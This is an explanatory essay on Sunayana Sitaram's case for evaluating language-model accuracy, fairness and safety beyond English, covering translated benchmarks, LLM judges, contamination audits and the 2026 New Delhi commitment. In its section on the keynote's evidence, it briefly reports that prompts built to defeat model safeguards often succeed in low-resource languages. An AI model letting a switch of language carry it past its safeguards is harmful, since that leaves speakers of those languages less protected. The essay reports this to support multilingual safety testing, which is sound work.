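# Sunayana Sitaram's case for testing AI fairness and safety beyond English

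## What Sitaram argues

Sunayana Sitaram is a principal researcher at Microsoft Research India who studies how well language technology works across languages and cultures. Much of that research involves testing large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer requests written in ordinary language. Sitaram's Microsoft Research profile also lists responsible AI, the field's name for work on fairness, safety and related harms.

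Researchers usually evaluate and compare LLMs with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The best-known benchmarks are in English, and most of those in other languages were translated by people or software, usually from English. Sitaram thinks this practice hides failures, especially in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data even if many people speak them.

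Sitaram argues that a high score in English does not show how a model performs in another language. Translating the English test is not enough, because the questions still reflect the needs and dangers that their English-speaking author had in mind. Anyone who claims that a model works in a language therefore needs evidence from people who speak it. Sitaram's fullest solo presentation of this argument was *Towards Representative, Trustworthy and Scalable Multilingual, Multi-cultural Evaluation*, a keynote at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025. Most of the research behind the argument has several authors.

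### Why English scores do not carry over

A model's English score can mislead because the model may do worse in other languages or may never have been tested in them. Sitaram described both problems on a May 2024 podcast (Microsoft Research, 2024). Abilities that users see in English, such as good reasoning, may be missing in other languages, and LLMs tend to do well in languages that have plenty of text on the web and use the Latin script. At that point, researchers had tested models in between 50 and 100 of the world's roughly 6,000 languages. Sitaram said nobody knew whether the models could do anything at all in the rest. The untested languages are arguably the worse problem, since a developer who has measured a gap at least knows where to start.

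Some of the mechanics come from a half-day tutorial in Toronto in July 2023, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). *Everything you need to know about Multilingual LLMs* (Patra, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) had six presenters from Microsoft. According to the slides, which list who taught each main part, Kabir Ahuja covered evaluation, Monojit Choudhury responsible AI, Kalika Bali work with language communities, and Sitaram prompting, or how to word requests to a model. The material on fairness and communities therefore comes from Sitaram's close colleagues, and it would be a mistake to quote it as Sitaram's own words.

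Ahuja explained one reason why script and language matter. Before an LLM processes a text, software splits the words into smaller pieces called tokens. The software's "fertility" in a language is the average number of tokens per word. If three words break into 2, 3 and 2 tokens, fertility is (2 + 3 + 2) / 3, or about 2.33. Ahuja linked high fertility to weaker performance and higher cost, since commercial providers charge by the token.

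Ahuja also gave an example. Researchers took mBERT, an older model trained on text in 104 languages, taught it a task using only English examples, and then tested it in several languages. Its accuracy was 80.8% in English, 73.4% in French, 67.8% in Chinese and 49.7% in Swahili. The English score alone would have been a poor guide to how well the model worked for a Swahili speaker, though these figures don't indicate the size of the gap in current models.

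For languages with no test, Ahuja presented score prediction as a possible substitute. A statistical model learns from tested languages how performance depends on factors such as the amount of training text, grammatical similarity and vocabulary overlap, then estimates performance for the rest. Sitaram also worked on this in an earlier project called LITMUS. Prediction is a sensible stopgap, but it estimates the score a language would get on the same kind of benchmark, so if the benchmark tests the wrong things, the prediction will have the same flaw.

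In her part of the tutorial, Sitaram points out that a model's score depends on how the tester prompts it. A tester who wants a score in Swahili has to decide whether to write the instructions in English or Swahili, which language to use for the worked examples, and whether to translate the question into English first. According to the slides, no one strategy is best for every language and task. A published Swahili score therefore partly reflects the tester's skill, and ordinary users, who mostly type in their own language, may well get worse results.

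### What a translated test leaves out

In the keynote, Sitaram observed that LLMs do worse on the few benchmarks, or parts of benchmarks, that were not translated from English. Translation may raise the models' scores by keeping the content familiar, or the untranslated questions may simply be harder. Ahuja had also criticized translated questions in 2023 for losing cultural context and often using stilted wording that no native speaker would produce.

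Sitaram's main example involves no translation. A police officer writes in English that long hours of standing and walking on duty are causing knee pain, and asks which exercises could ease it. The chatbot recommends gentle strengthening routines on a Nordic track, a machine that imitates cross-country skiing, or on foam balance trainers. It also suggests stretching against wall-mounted bars during breaks at work. This equipment is uncommon in India, and police workplaces there rarely have bars on the wall, so the advice is of no practical use to the officer. Because the reply is fluent and on topic, a reviewer in California might approve it without noticing the problem.

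Translating the exchange into Marathi would preserve the fault, and a grader who checked only grammar and general medical sense would still miss it. Sitaram used the exchange to explain why communities should take part in evaluation, but a single exchange cannot show how often this happens. *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a partner in some of this work, describes a more serious case of the same type. A woman asks how to stay safe from a violent husband without sending him to jail, and the chatbot cites a statute.

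Translation can also invalidate a fairness test. Choudhury's part of the tutorial described a common check for gender bias, which compares how a model completes "He likes ..." and "She likes ...". This works because English pronouns mark gender. Hindi marks gender through agreement with other words, and Bangla does not mark it grammatically at all, so the two prompts become the same sentence in Bangla. The test would then find no difference, and a careless reader might conclude that the model has no bias. According to Choudhury's slides, how a language marks gender has no correlation with whether a text or a society is biased.

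There is also the matter of which biases anyone thinks to look for. Choudhury noted that most research covers gender, sexual orientation, religion and ethnicity, with little on caste, on the dominance of some languages over others, or on food habits. No amount of careful translation will add a question about caste to a test that never had one. (Choudhury and Sitaram had made the wider case that year in a survey of fairness research with Krithika Ramesh.)

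### Evidence from speakers

On a Microsoft Research podcast, Sitaram said that an LLM works in a language only if it can reason, complete tasks, avoid making things up and produce text that sounds natural to a native speaker, and is also safe, fair and free of bias in that language. Taken literally, models fail this standard in English as well, and Sitaram set no thresholds. The standard is useful because it doesn't allow a good result on one criterion to substitute for results on the others. For example, a high reading-comprehension score in Tamil is no evidence that a model is safe in Tamil.

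Several items on that list need a person who knows the language, and some need a person who knows the place. Sitaram's recommended alternative is culturally grounded evaluation, in which the questions and scoring criteria come from the life, norms and needs of the language's speakers. Bali's part of the tutorial suggests why outsiders guess badly. The communities wanted different things. Speakers of Gondi (2.3 million people in south and central India) asked for access to information available in Hindi. Speakers of Mundari (about a million, in the east) asked for digital resources to teach their language, and speakers of Idu Mishmi (between 11,000 and 17,000, in the north-east) asked for a dictionary and a keyboard. A question-answering benchmark would not have revealed that Idu Mishmi speakers needed a keyboard. Bali advised developers to involve users in evaluation early, so that they see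 both the steady improvements and the persistent faults, such as inconsistency between dialects in Gondi translation.

An LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers, is a faster and cheaper substitute for human evaluators. The tester can give the judge one answer at a time with a list of criteria (standalone evaluation) or ask it which of two answers is better (pairwise comparison). Judges have known weaknesses even in English. In her keynote, Sitaram said that they favor answers in their own style, tend to score too generously, and are sensitive to the order and length of the answers.

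Sitaram said on the podcast that GPT, OpenAI's family of models, is generally a very good evaluator but a poor one in the languages it already handles badly. It is therefore least reliable where people most need to know how a model performs. Sitaram proposes dividing the work between people and the LLM. Both first score the same answers, so that researchers can see point by point where the LLM disagrees with people. The researchers use those disagreements to improve the LLM as an evaluator, then repeat the process. Eventually the LLM scores the items it has shown it can handle, and people score the rest as "the ultimate authority on the evaluation".

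This design seems right, but it saves less work than it first appears to. Nobody can know which Assamese answers to leave to the judge without human scores in Assamese, and the languages where judges are weakest will need the most human effort. By the 2025 keynote, Sitaram's advice was stricter: LLM judges should be used sparingly, and only after measuring how far they agree with human evaluators. But the same keynote also described work in progress on software that picks the best judging method from many tuned judges.

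Sitaram acknowledged in 2024 that relying on speakers has a problem. Culture is hard to define and "deeply personal", and one person's mix of influences does not generalise easily to a whole population. A panel of Hindi speakers from one city may agree with each other and still be wrong about what a farmer three states away would find useful.

### The keynote's tests and recommendations

Sitaram's keynote grouped the weaknesses of multilingual evaluation under three headings, which also work as tests that an evaluation should pass.

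- **Coverage** asks which languages, dialects and cultures an evaluation includes. Sitaram finds the present range very limited and tilted towards high-resource languages and towards rich, industrialised, Western societies.
- **Representativeness** asks whether the content resembles what speakers need. Translated, US-centred questions fail here even when the list of languages is long.
- **Trust and scientific rigor** asks whether the numbers deserve belief. The main threats are unreliable LLM judges and contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which can inflate its score.

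The keynote's central factual claim is that a "clear and substantial gap" separates English from other languages in accuracy, safety, cultural understanding and robustness to adversarial inputs (requests written to make a model misbehave), and that the gap widens for languages with fewer resources. Sitaram relied on other people's studies for much of this. Jain and colleagues (2024) tested 17 languages and found more toxic output as a language's resources decreased. Two 2023 papers, by Deng and colleagues and by Yong and colleagues, reported that prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards often succeeded in low-resource languages. Tao and colleagues (2024) found that models lean towards Western cultural norms, and Sitaram added that they do so even when replying in other languages. These findings concern different problems, so a developer could close the gap in accuracy without closing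 the one in safety.

Sitaram recommends that developers build a separate benchmark for each language and culture. They should not assemble it from web pages or existing benchmarks, since a model may already have trained on both. They should make the test resemble the real task as closely as they can, by involving the intended users where feasible. If important decisions will depend on the results, they should avoid releasing the benchmark.

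Two of these recommendations have drawbacks. A private benchmark is harder to contaminate but also harder for outsiders to check, which fits poorly with a call for more trust. The advice makes most sense where an independent body holds the questions. Separate benchmarks for each language are expensive to make and difficult to compare. If the Hindi and Tamil tests contain different questions, a lower score in Tamil may mean a weaker model or just a harder test. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, a benchmark audit that Sitaram co-wrote, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) accept a tension between covering many languages and representing each of them well. Sitaram's talks have shown the same concern. At a Microsoft Research India summit, Sitaram gave a talk titled "Bridging Divides in AI Across Languages, Cultures, and Contexts", appearing alongside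 Ganguly, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) in *Session on Inclusive AI*.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The talks tend to combine three claims that are worth separating, because a study that supports one may be irrelevant to another.

**Capability differs by language.** This is the easiest claim to test. Researchers give a model equivalent tasks in several languages and compare the scores. Translated benchmarks are of some use here because they change the language but keep the content the same. This claim is also the most likely to become outdated, because each new generation of models can narrow the gap.

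**Safety and fairness differ by language.** In the tutorial, Choudhury distinguished two kinds of fairness. One concerns the content of replies, which may be biased or offensive. The other concerns performance, which should be equal across languages, or at least fair by some stated definition. Suppose one model scores 90% in English and 50% in Swahili, and a second scores 75% and 65%. Both average 70%. Choudhury presented a rule, drawn from the philosopher John Rawls, that prefers the model with the higher score in its worst language, which here is the second. Unequal accuracy is evidence only about fairness in performance. Showing that replies are more biased or more dangerous in Swahili requires examining the replies with a test that makes sense in Swahili.

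**Native speakers see what automated tests miss.** To test this claim, researchers need people and automated judges to assess the same answers. Sitaram has pursued this in two Indian projects, Pariksha and Samiksha, with workers from the data company Karya. Samiksha also involved civil society organisations (CSOs), which are non-governmental groups that work with a community in fields such as health or law. Disagreement between people and automated judges is not enough to establish the claim, because a speaker may prefer a warm, fluent answer that contains a medical error, and the automated judge may catch the error. The claim is stronger when speakers agree among themselves, when they can say what is wrong with an answer, and when an expert confirms it.

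## Reviews of fairness and safety tests outside English

One way to check Sitaram's argument is to see which languages and harms existing tests leave out. Sitaram has co-written two reviews that do this. The first, *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* (Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury, 2023), surveys research on bias. The second, a 2026 audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, covers multilingual benchmarks of all kinds. Separate reviews of safety tests by other researchers help in judging how far to trust the audit.

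### Why English bias tests transfer badly

Ramesh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unfairness. Representational harm means misrepresenting a group, through stereotypes, negative associations or a failure to acknowledge that the group exists. A model does this kind of harm if it associates a caste name with dirt. Allocational harm means distributing resources or opportunities unequally between groups, and they note that it can include a model working badly in a low-resource language. A clinic's chatbot would do allocational harm if it gave sound advice to Hindi speakers and poor advice to Gondi speakers.

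Much of the research they surveyed looks for stereotypes, mostly about gender and mostly in English. A well-known example is the Word Embedding Association Test. Language software stores each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words that people use in similar ways get similar numbers. The test measures whether the embedding of a word such as "engineer" is closer to those of male words or female words. English grammar gives "engineer" no gender, so if its embedding is closer to that of "he", the difference probably reflects a stereotype in the training text.

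A tester who applied the English method unchanged to Spanish could mistake grammar for prejudice. "Agua" (water), for example, is a feminine noun, so the tester might find it close to female words even though it does not refer to a woman. Ramesh and colleagues describe a method that Zhou and colleagues (2019) designed for languages with grammatical gender. It splits the gender information in Spanish embeddings into a grammatical part and a part that concerns meaning. Names of occupations still leaned male or female on the part that concerns meaning, so the embeddings did contain bias.

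Even the corrected test has limited value for a chatbot's users. Ramesh and colleagues report that bias in embeddings correlates poorly with bias in a system's output, so testers also have to examine the output itself.

Local categories are harder to deal with than grammar. India and Nepal have caste hierarchies with similar roots, but they differ in which castes are present and what people call them. A caste test written for India would need rethinking in Nepal, even if it were translated well. Tests about gender have the same problem. The Acaults of Myanmar do not treat transsexualism, transvestism and homosexuality as distinct, so a test built on those distinctions would misdescribe them.

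The survey lists seven datasets for measuring fairness beyond English. All seven cover gender, but none covers caste. They span twelve languages, including English, and none of the twelve is from South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. The 2023 list is a poor guide to what exists now, but it shows how narrow the field was when Sitaram and colleagues began making this case.

Translation succeeded in one study in the survey. Kaneko and colleagues (2022) measured gender bias in eight languages using parallel texts, which have the same meaning in two languages, and their scores correlated well with human judgements. This suggests that translation can work for a bias that English tests already cover.

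### What the 2026 audit counted

Uppadhyay and colleagues collected 51 public benchmarks, containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. They gave the paper behind each benchmark to Claude Opus 4.6, an LLM made by Anthropic, and asked it to extract the languages and details of how each dataset was built, including whether the questions were translations, whether native speakers had helped to label the data, and whether the content was culturally grounded. The LLM had to give a supporting passage and a confidence rating for each answer. The researchers then checked the answers by hand against the original papers and dataset pages. This procedure seems sound for facts such as the list of languages. Cultural grounding is more a matter of opinion, and the researchers don't report how often their reviewers agreed about it.

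Most of the audit's percentages refer to dataset–language instances, so a dataset in ten languages counts ten times. By this measure, 56% of instances are translated from English, 36% originated in the language itself, and 8% are partly adapted. If each dataset is counted once, the translated share falls to 35%. The figures differ because translated datasets tend to cover more languages, since translating existing questions takes less work than writing new ones in each language.

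Most of the languages the audit found get very little testing. The audit sorts languages into six classes by how much digital text and labelled data they have, and 65% of the languages it found belong to the two poorest classes. The ten best-resourced languages each have tests in a median of 14 task categories, such as mathematics, summarizing and coding. The 160 languages in the bottom three classes typically have tests in one to three categories, all from a single benchmark. In the poorest class, translation and sorting texts (by sentiment, for example) make up more than half of all entries. A developer could truthfully say that a benchmark includes such a language while knowing almost nothing about how a chatbot would answer a question in it.

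Of the 219 languages, 82 appear in only one benchmark, so a mistake in that benchmark may go unnoticed.

### Breadth against local validity

The audit found that the benchmarks with the most languages rely most on translation and have the least cultural grounding, while the most locally valid ones cover few languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues call this tension inherent. Ramesh and colleagues had gone further in 2023, arguing that the world has too many languages and cultures for fairness datasets ever to cover them all, and that the field should therefore move beyond measuring bias one dataset at a time.

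They did not estimate the work involved, but later projects allow a rough estimate. Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, including AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages. Building AfriHate took more than 20 institutions. At 15 languages per project, covering the world's roughly 7,000 languages would take more than 450 such projects for hate speech alone. Slurs and stereotypes also change, so the tests would need regular revision. The 2023 argument looks right as a claim about complete coverage.

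It is less persuasive as a reason to move away from datasets. A test in Bengali is useful to Bengali speakers even if no one writes one in Idu Mishmi. Ramesh and colleagues also say little about what would replace datasets, and their closing recommendations include better benchmarks that cover more cultures.

Sitaram's 2025 advice to build a separate benchmark for each language and culture makes more sense as advice about method than as a call to cover every language on earth. When developers decide to test a language, they should build the test for that language. Read this way, the advice is consistent with the position Sitaram and two co-authors took two years earlier, when they called covering every language infeasible. Building tests locally does mean covering fewer languages for the same money. Which languages should come first, and what the others should get in the meantime, are still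 open questions.

*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests dividing languages into tiers. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) High-priority languages would get full testing, a second group would get basic testing, and low-resource languages would get a minimum safety check and some research funding. Some such scheme is probably unavoidable, but the criteria for the top tier include both the number of speakers and the availability of resources, and these can conflict. Bengali, for example, has about 230 million native speakers, yet researchers commonly class it as low-resource. If availability of resources takes priority, the tiers will reproduce the gap between languages that they are meant to manage.

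Mustafa and Wu favor hybrids, which combine local writing with translated or machine-generated material. They scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine features, such as native data and locally derived categories of harm. Two hybrids tied for the highest total, 14 out of 18. One of them, RTP-LX, covers 28 languages. Its makers paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to translate the prompts and adapt them to each culture. So budget explains part of the conflict between breadth and validity. The scores are rough, though, because when the second author rescored a sample of 12 benchmarks, the two agreed exactly only 51% of the time.

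Money and better tools also improve some parts of a test more than others. LinguaSafe, another hybrid, used LLMs and human editors to cut translation errors in Bengali from 71% to 12%, but its list of harms was still Western.

### How much safety testing exists

Safety and toxicity tests make up about 1% of the audit's entries for the lowest-resource languages, compared with 7% for the best-resourced. The audit's text gives a total of "roughly 25" safety entries, but its percentages imply about 100, so the shares are the better guide. About half of the safety entries are for European languages and only four are for South Asian ones, although the audit covers 43 South Asian languages.

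Uppadhyay and colleagues overstate the gap when they conclude that safety coverage for low-resource languages is "effectively nonexistent". Only four of their 51 benchmarks are purely safety or toxicity tests, whereas Mustafa and Wu found 27 safety benchmarks. These include AfriHate, the Indonesian test IndoSafety and the Bengali test BanglaGuard, none of which Uppadhyay and colleagues list. A wider search would have raised the totals but probably not removed the imbalance, since Mustafa and Wu judged that only 7 of their 27 focus mainly on low-resource languages.

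Their review also describes problems with how the tests were made. SafetyBench, a Chinese and English benchmark, switched to another translation service because ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe content and sometimes altered unsafe answers. It also dropped the category of sensitive topics because the Chinese and English answers diverged on political questions. CultureGuard replaced the American Social Security number with Aadhaar, India's identity number, but kept a Western list of harms. IndoSafety went further and added seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and misreadings of Pancasila, the national philosophy. Of the 27 safety benchmarks, 18 make no allowance for dialect or for people who mix languages.

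It is less clear whether local content exposes more failures. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 53% of the time on FLAMES, a test that draws on Chinese values such as harmony, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two other Chinese-language tests. But those two also used simpler prompts, so much of the difference may be due to better attacks in FLAMES.

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) counted papers on LLM safety for *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*. They searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics from 2020 to 2024 for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety". They labelled the nearly 300 resulting papers by hand for topic and language, and discarded the 28% that had nothing to do with LLM safety.

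English appeared in about ten times as many papers as Chinese, which came second. Smaller languages mostly appeared in papers that covered many languages at once. Afrikaans, for instance, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages and so had little room to examine how people threaten or insult each other in Afrikaans. About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, whereas every paper on other languages did.

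Yong and colleagues say that the imbalance has grown, and in absolute numbers it has. English-only papers outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. But in their yearly counts, the share of papers covering another language was about 23% in both 2023 (8 of 34) and 2024 (35 of 153), so research on other languages was growing about as fast as research on English, from a much lower base. Their search also missed papers that use "toxicity" or "hate speech" but not "safe", and those terms may well be more common in work on other languages. Even so, their result agrees with that of the audit, which counted different things.

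### What developers report, and what a missing test means

Uppadhyay and colleagues checked the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. Eight gave no results on any multilingual benchmark. Only four reported multilingual safety evaluation: Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The others reported safety tests in English only or none at all. This count dates from April 2026.

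Yong and colleagues had found something similar a year earlier among highly ranked models with published reports. Of 24 such models, 20 offered wide multilingual support, but only 5 reported safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) in several languages. The two counts used different models and criteria, so they cannot show a trend. Both also measure only what companies disclose, so they could miss tests that a company ran in Hindi but did not report.

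None of these reviews measured how much harm models do. A missing safety test in Assamese means that nobody has evidence from that kind of test about whether a model is safe in Assamese. Models are sometimes less safe in languages with few resources and few tests, but not always. In scores that Yong and colleagues took from Wang and colleagues (2024), an older open model called Vicuna got 94 for harmlessness in English and 18 in Bengali. But Mustafa and Wu describe a shared task on detecting hate speech in which the best system did better in Bodo, the lowest-resource of the four languages, than in English. The organizers attributed this partly to the quality of the Bodo dataset.

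The reviews support Sitaram's narrower point that safety tests in English are no basis for calling a model safe in other languages. Finding out whether it is safe requires testing it in those languages. Vij (2026) and 45 co-authors describe one such effort, led by Singapore's AI safety institute, in which government bodies from several countries tested two models in ten languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili.

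### The New Delhi commitment

In February 2026, leading AI companies endorsed two voluntary commitments at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. One is to publish anonymized data on how people use their systems, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The other, on testing, is called "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". India's technology ministry described it as an effort to make AI systems effective "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

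The Indian participants included Sarvam and BharatGen, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. Uppadhyay and colleagues found little published evidence that BharatGen's model had been evaluated in multiple languages. Sarvam had trained its model on 22 Indian languages, but its reported results appeared to come mainly from one new benchmark scored by an LLM.

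The commitment's wording is loose, and a company could arguably satisfy it by running a translated benchmark in a few more languages. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcomed the commitment as "a massive step forward" but warned that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want outside evaluators who are independent of the companies and not chosen by them. They also want companies to publish detailed results and tell the communities they consulted what has changed. Their example of a bad test is a health benchmark translated from English into an Indian language, which might omit the questions that Indian users have about tuberculosis.

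The critics are right that publication matters most, because without published results nobody outside a company can tell a serious local test from one that was merely translated. *The Big Picture*, an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, gives the next AI summit as the deadline for the usage data but gives no deadline for the evaluations. It expects companies to report progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Few such reports seem to have appeared so far.

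Uppadhyay and colleagues cite the commitment in support of their argument. Bhatia and colleagues attribute it to years of work by language researchers, academics and civil society advocates, without naming Sitaram. Sitaram's research is part of that wider effort, but this is not enough to credit Sitaram with the commitment or with helping to draft it.

At the time of the summit, the Microsoft executives Smith and Crampton announced in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* that the company was helping to lead an extension of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The pilot has 7,000 prompts that combine text and images, in Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Japanese and Korean. They criticize evaluation tools that depend on machine translation and say that this one "builds from the ground up".

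MLCommons is less clear about where its prompts come from. *AILuminate Multimodal* says that the prompts are not simply translations from English and that native speakers validate them. But *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) says that the team has translated each English prompt into at least one local language, alongside examples that people wrote in regional dialects. Both statements can be true if people in the region wrote the English prompts about local dangers. An English prompt written in Chennai may be more local than a Tamil prompt based on a Californian list of harms. Outsiders would need to know who wrote the prompts to judge how local the test is. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still listed all five Asian languages as planned additions to the benchmark.

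## Controlled comparisons between languages

Researchers need experiments, not just reviews that count tests, to learn how a model's behavior changes with the language. If a test's Urdu questions mean the same as its English ones and are no harder, a lower Urdu score reflects how well the model handles Urdu. Much of the disagreement about these studies is over whether the questions meet those conditions.

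### MEGA and MEGAVERSE

Sitaram co-wrote two of the early large comparisons. The first, *MEGA* (Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023), tested two GPT-3.5 models, GPT-4 and the open model BLOOMZ on 16 datasets covering 70 languages. The tasks included finding answers in a passage, summarizing, labelling names and detecting toxic comments.

The XNLI dataset tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 76.2% in English and 49.1% in Urdu, where guessing would score about 33%. Translating the Urdu questions into English first raised the score only to 54%. Translation helped GPT-4 much more in Burmese, raising its accuracy from 77.6% to 93.2% on XStoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending to a short story. GPT-4 could evidently reason about most of the stories but had trouble reading them in Burmese. This ability is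 of little use to Burmese speakers unless the product translates for them.

Ahuja and colleagues also looked for causes of the differences between languages. On six tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored lower in languages with higher fertility (the number of tokens per word), which was about 10 in Malayalam and Tamil. The amount of training text seemed to matter too. French and Japanese had similar fertility, but on PAWS-X, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the model got 72.1% in French and 67% in Japanese. GPT-3, an earlier model, was trained on about 3.5 billion tokens of French and 214 million of Japanese.

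In MEGA, the researchers chose the prompt wording by testing it on English questions, then used the same wording for every language. They did this to save money, but it may have widened the gaps.

*MEGAVERSE* (Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to 22 datasets and 83 languages. (Kabir Ahuja led MEGA and Sanchit Ahuja led MEGAVERSE.) It added Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro and several smaller open models. The large models did better than the small ones, especially in low-resource languages. On XNLI, every model did best in English, slightly worse in German and Greek, and worse still in languages such as Hindi, Thai, Urdu and Swahili. No model did well in Quechua on XCOPA, a test of cause and effect.

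Some of the low scores probably had little to do with language. Meta's Llama 2 models scored zero in every language on a version of XNLI for Indian languages. A model that guessed would have got about a third right, so the Llama models probably failed to answer in the required format.

### How large the gap is now

Those models are long out of date, and there is good evidence that the gap has narrowed since GPT-3.5. In MEGA, average accuracy across languages rose from 62.1% with GPT-3.5-Turbo to 75.4% with GPT-4 on XNLI, and from 79.1% to 89.7% on XCOPA. In *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025) reanalyzed 1,364 of MEGA's scores and found that the newer OpenAI models were better overall and performed more evenly across languages.

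Their method corrects for differences in which tests cover each language. Haitian Creole, for example, appeared only in XCOPA, which was easy for the models. A simple average of scores put it among the ten best-served languages, but the corrected ranking put it 34th.

Hu and colleagues measure evenness by dividing each score by the score they would expect of a typical model in that language and task. A model that gets 50% in Urdu, where 50% is typical, loses nothing. The measure shows whether a model has larger gaps between languages than its rivals do, but not whether it serves Urdu speakers as well as English speakers. By this measure, two small, older models, mBERT and mT5-Base, were more even than GPT-4, although their scores were lower.

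Easy tests also have a ceiling. GPT-4 had already reached 99.6% on XCOPA in English, so almost any later gain in another language had to shrink the gap. Those gains are real and benefit speakers of the languages, but a harder test can show a wide gap again. MMLU-ProX, a benchmark from March 2025, has the same 11,829 questions in each of 13 languages. According to the summary in *Multilingual prompt engineering challenges* (2026), it showed a 30-point gap between English and Swahili.

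These studies don't show how large the gap is in the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models, which are much stronger than the models tested. Developers' own reports are hard to compare. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked which multilingual benchmarks developers had reported for each of 23 model releases, and 93% of the possible results were missing. Developers had hardly used locally written tests such as MILU, which covers Indian languages. Even if they reported every benchmark, most of the world's languages would still be left out. In *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, Issaka, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) count fewer than 30 languages with comprehensive benchmarks that are not machine translations.

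Sitaram's claim of a "clear and substantial gap" in accuracy is well supported for low-resource languages, at least up to early 2025. For languages such as German or French, "substantial" is probably too strong now.

### Memorized questions

Contamination can also distort these scores. Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, checked seven open models against seven popular benchmarks. A model that has never seen a benchmark's published file should not assign a higher probability to the published order of the questions than to a shuffled one. The researchers compared the probability each model assigned to the published order with those it assigned to 768 random shuffles, and counted a clearly higher probability for the published order as contamination.

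Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and benchmark showed no sign of a leak. The method cannot measure how much of a benchmark leaked or how much the leak raised the score. The researchers also pooled questions from all of a benchmark's languages, so a positive result does not show which language's questions leaked.

The 2026 audit used a method called STAMP, which tests more directly whether scores are inflated. An LLM reworded each question nine ways without changing its meaning. A model that understands the question should do about equally well on all ten versions. If it does reliably better on the original, it has probably memorized that wording.

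Uppadhyay and colleagues applied this method to seven recent models and nine datasets. They flagged 67.9% of model–language pairs on PAWS-X, 45.5% on MGSM (a set of school maths problems) and none on MILU. These are shares of pairs, not questions, so the PAWS-X figure does not mean that two thirds of the test leaked. The threshold would flag up to about 5% of pairs by chance, so the rates for Global MMLU (1.7%) and INCLUDE (1.0%), two other recent datasets, are not evidence of memorization.

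The two methods can give different results. The ordering test flagged all seven models on FLORES, a translation benchmark, while STAMP flagged 1.2% of pairs. A model may have been trained on a file without gaining much from it.

The audit acknowledges that both methods have trouble with low-resource languages. If the LLM that rewords the questions writes poor Amharic, the comparison becomes noisy and memorization is harder to detect, so a low contamination rate may only mean that the detector works badly in that language. The audit's second check is a quiz that asks the model to pick the original question out of near-copies. Its results can also depend on the dataset name given in the prompt. Changing only that name, with the same 100 questions, moved one model's recognition rate by 23 points.

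The effect of contamination on the gap between languages is less clear. In MEGA, Ahuja and colleagues argued that the true gap might be wider than the one they measured, which would follow if leaks had helped other languages more than English. Later evidence suggests that leaks helped English more. In the audit's quiz, models recognized 47.6% of English PAWS-X questions and 30.1% of those in other languages. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scores fell by 24% in English, 17% in French and 18% in Spanish when new problems generated from templates replaced a fixed set of maths problems. If leaks have raised English scores most, some published gaps are too wide. But the new problems may also be harder, and the quiz works worst in the languages with the fewest resources, so it is still uncertain whether the published gaps are too wide or too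 narrow.

### Should important benchmarks stay private?

The 2024 study supports Sitaram's advice to withhold benchmarks that important decisions depend on. Three older models had shown no sign of having been trained on XNLI, but all seven newer ones did. Tests found no such sign for MILU, but that may also change with newer models.

Losing outside checking is a drawback, however, because test sets contain mistakes. Kranti, Bernier-Colborne and colleagues, in *Test Set Quality in Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, checked recent French and Telugu test sets by hand and found several errors. In a private test, a badly translated Telugu question would lower the Telugu score without anyone outside knowing why.

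Keeping a benchmark private also protects it less than it appears to. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there. The benchmark then stays protected only if the developer, which has the most to gain from seeing the questions, promises not to train on them and keeps its promise.

Withholding test questions seems right when a hospital uses the test to decide whether to buy a chatbot, or a regulator uses it to decide whether to approve one. The test's holder should then publish a sample of the questions, let independent speakers of the language inspect the rest in confidence, and release old questions once new ones replace them. Withholding questions seems wrong as a general rule for languages that have only one or two tests, because local researchers need those tests too.

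### Is translation good enough?

A serious objection to Sitaram's call for locally written tests is that translation is cheap, and without translated tests many languages would realistically have none.

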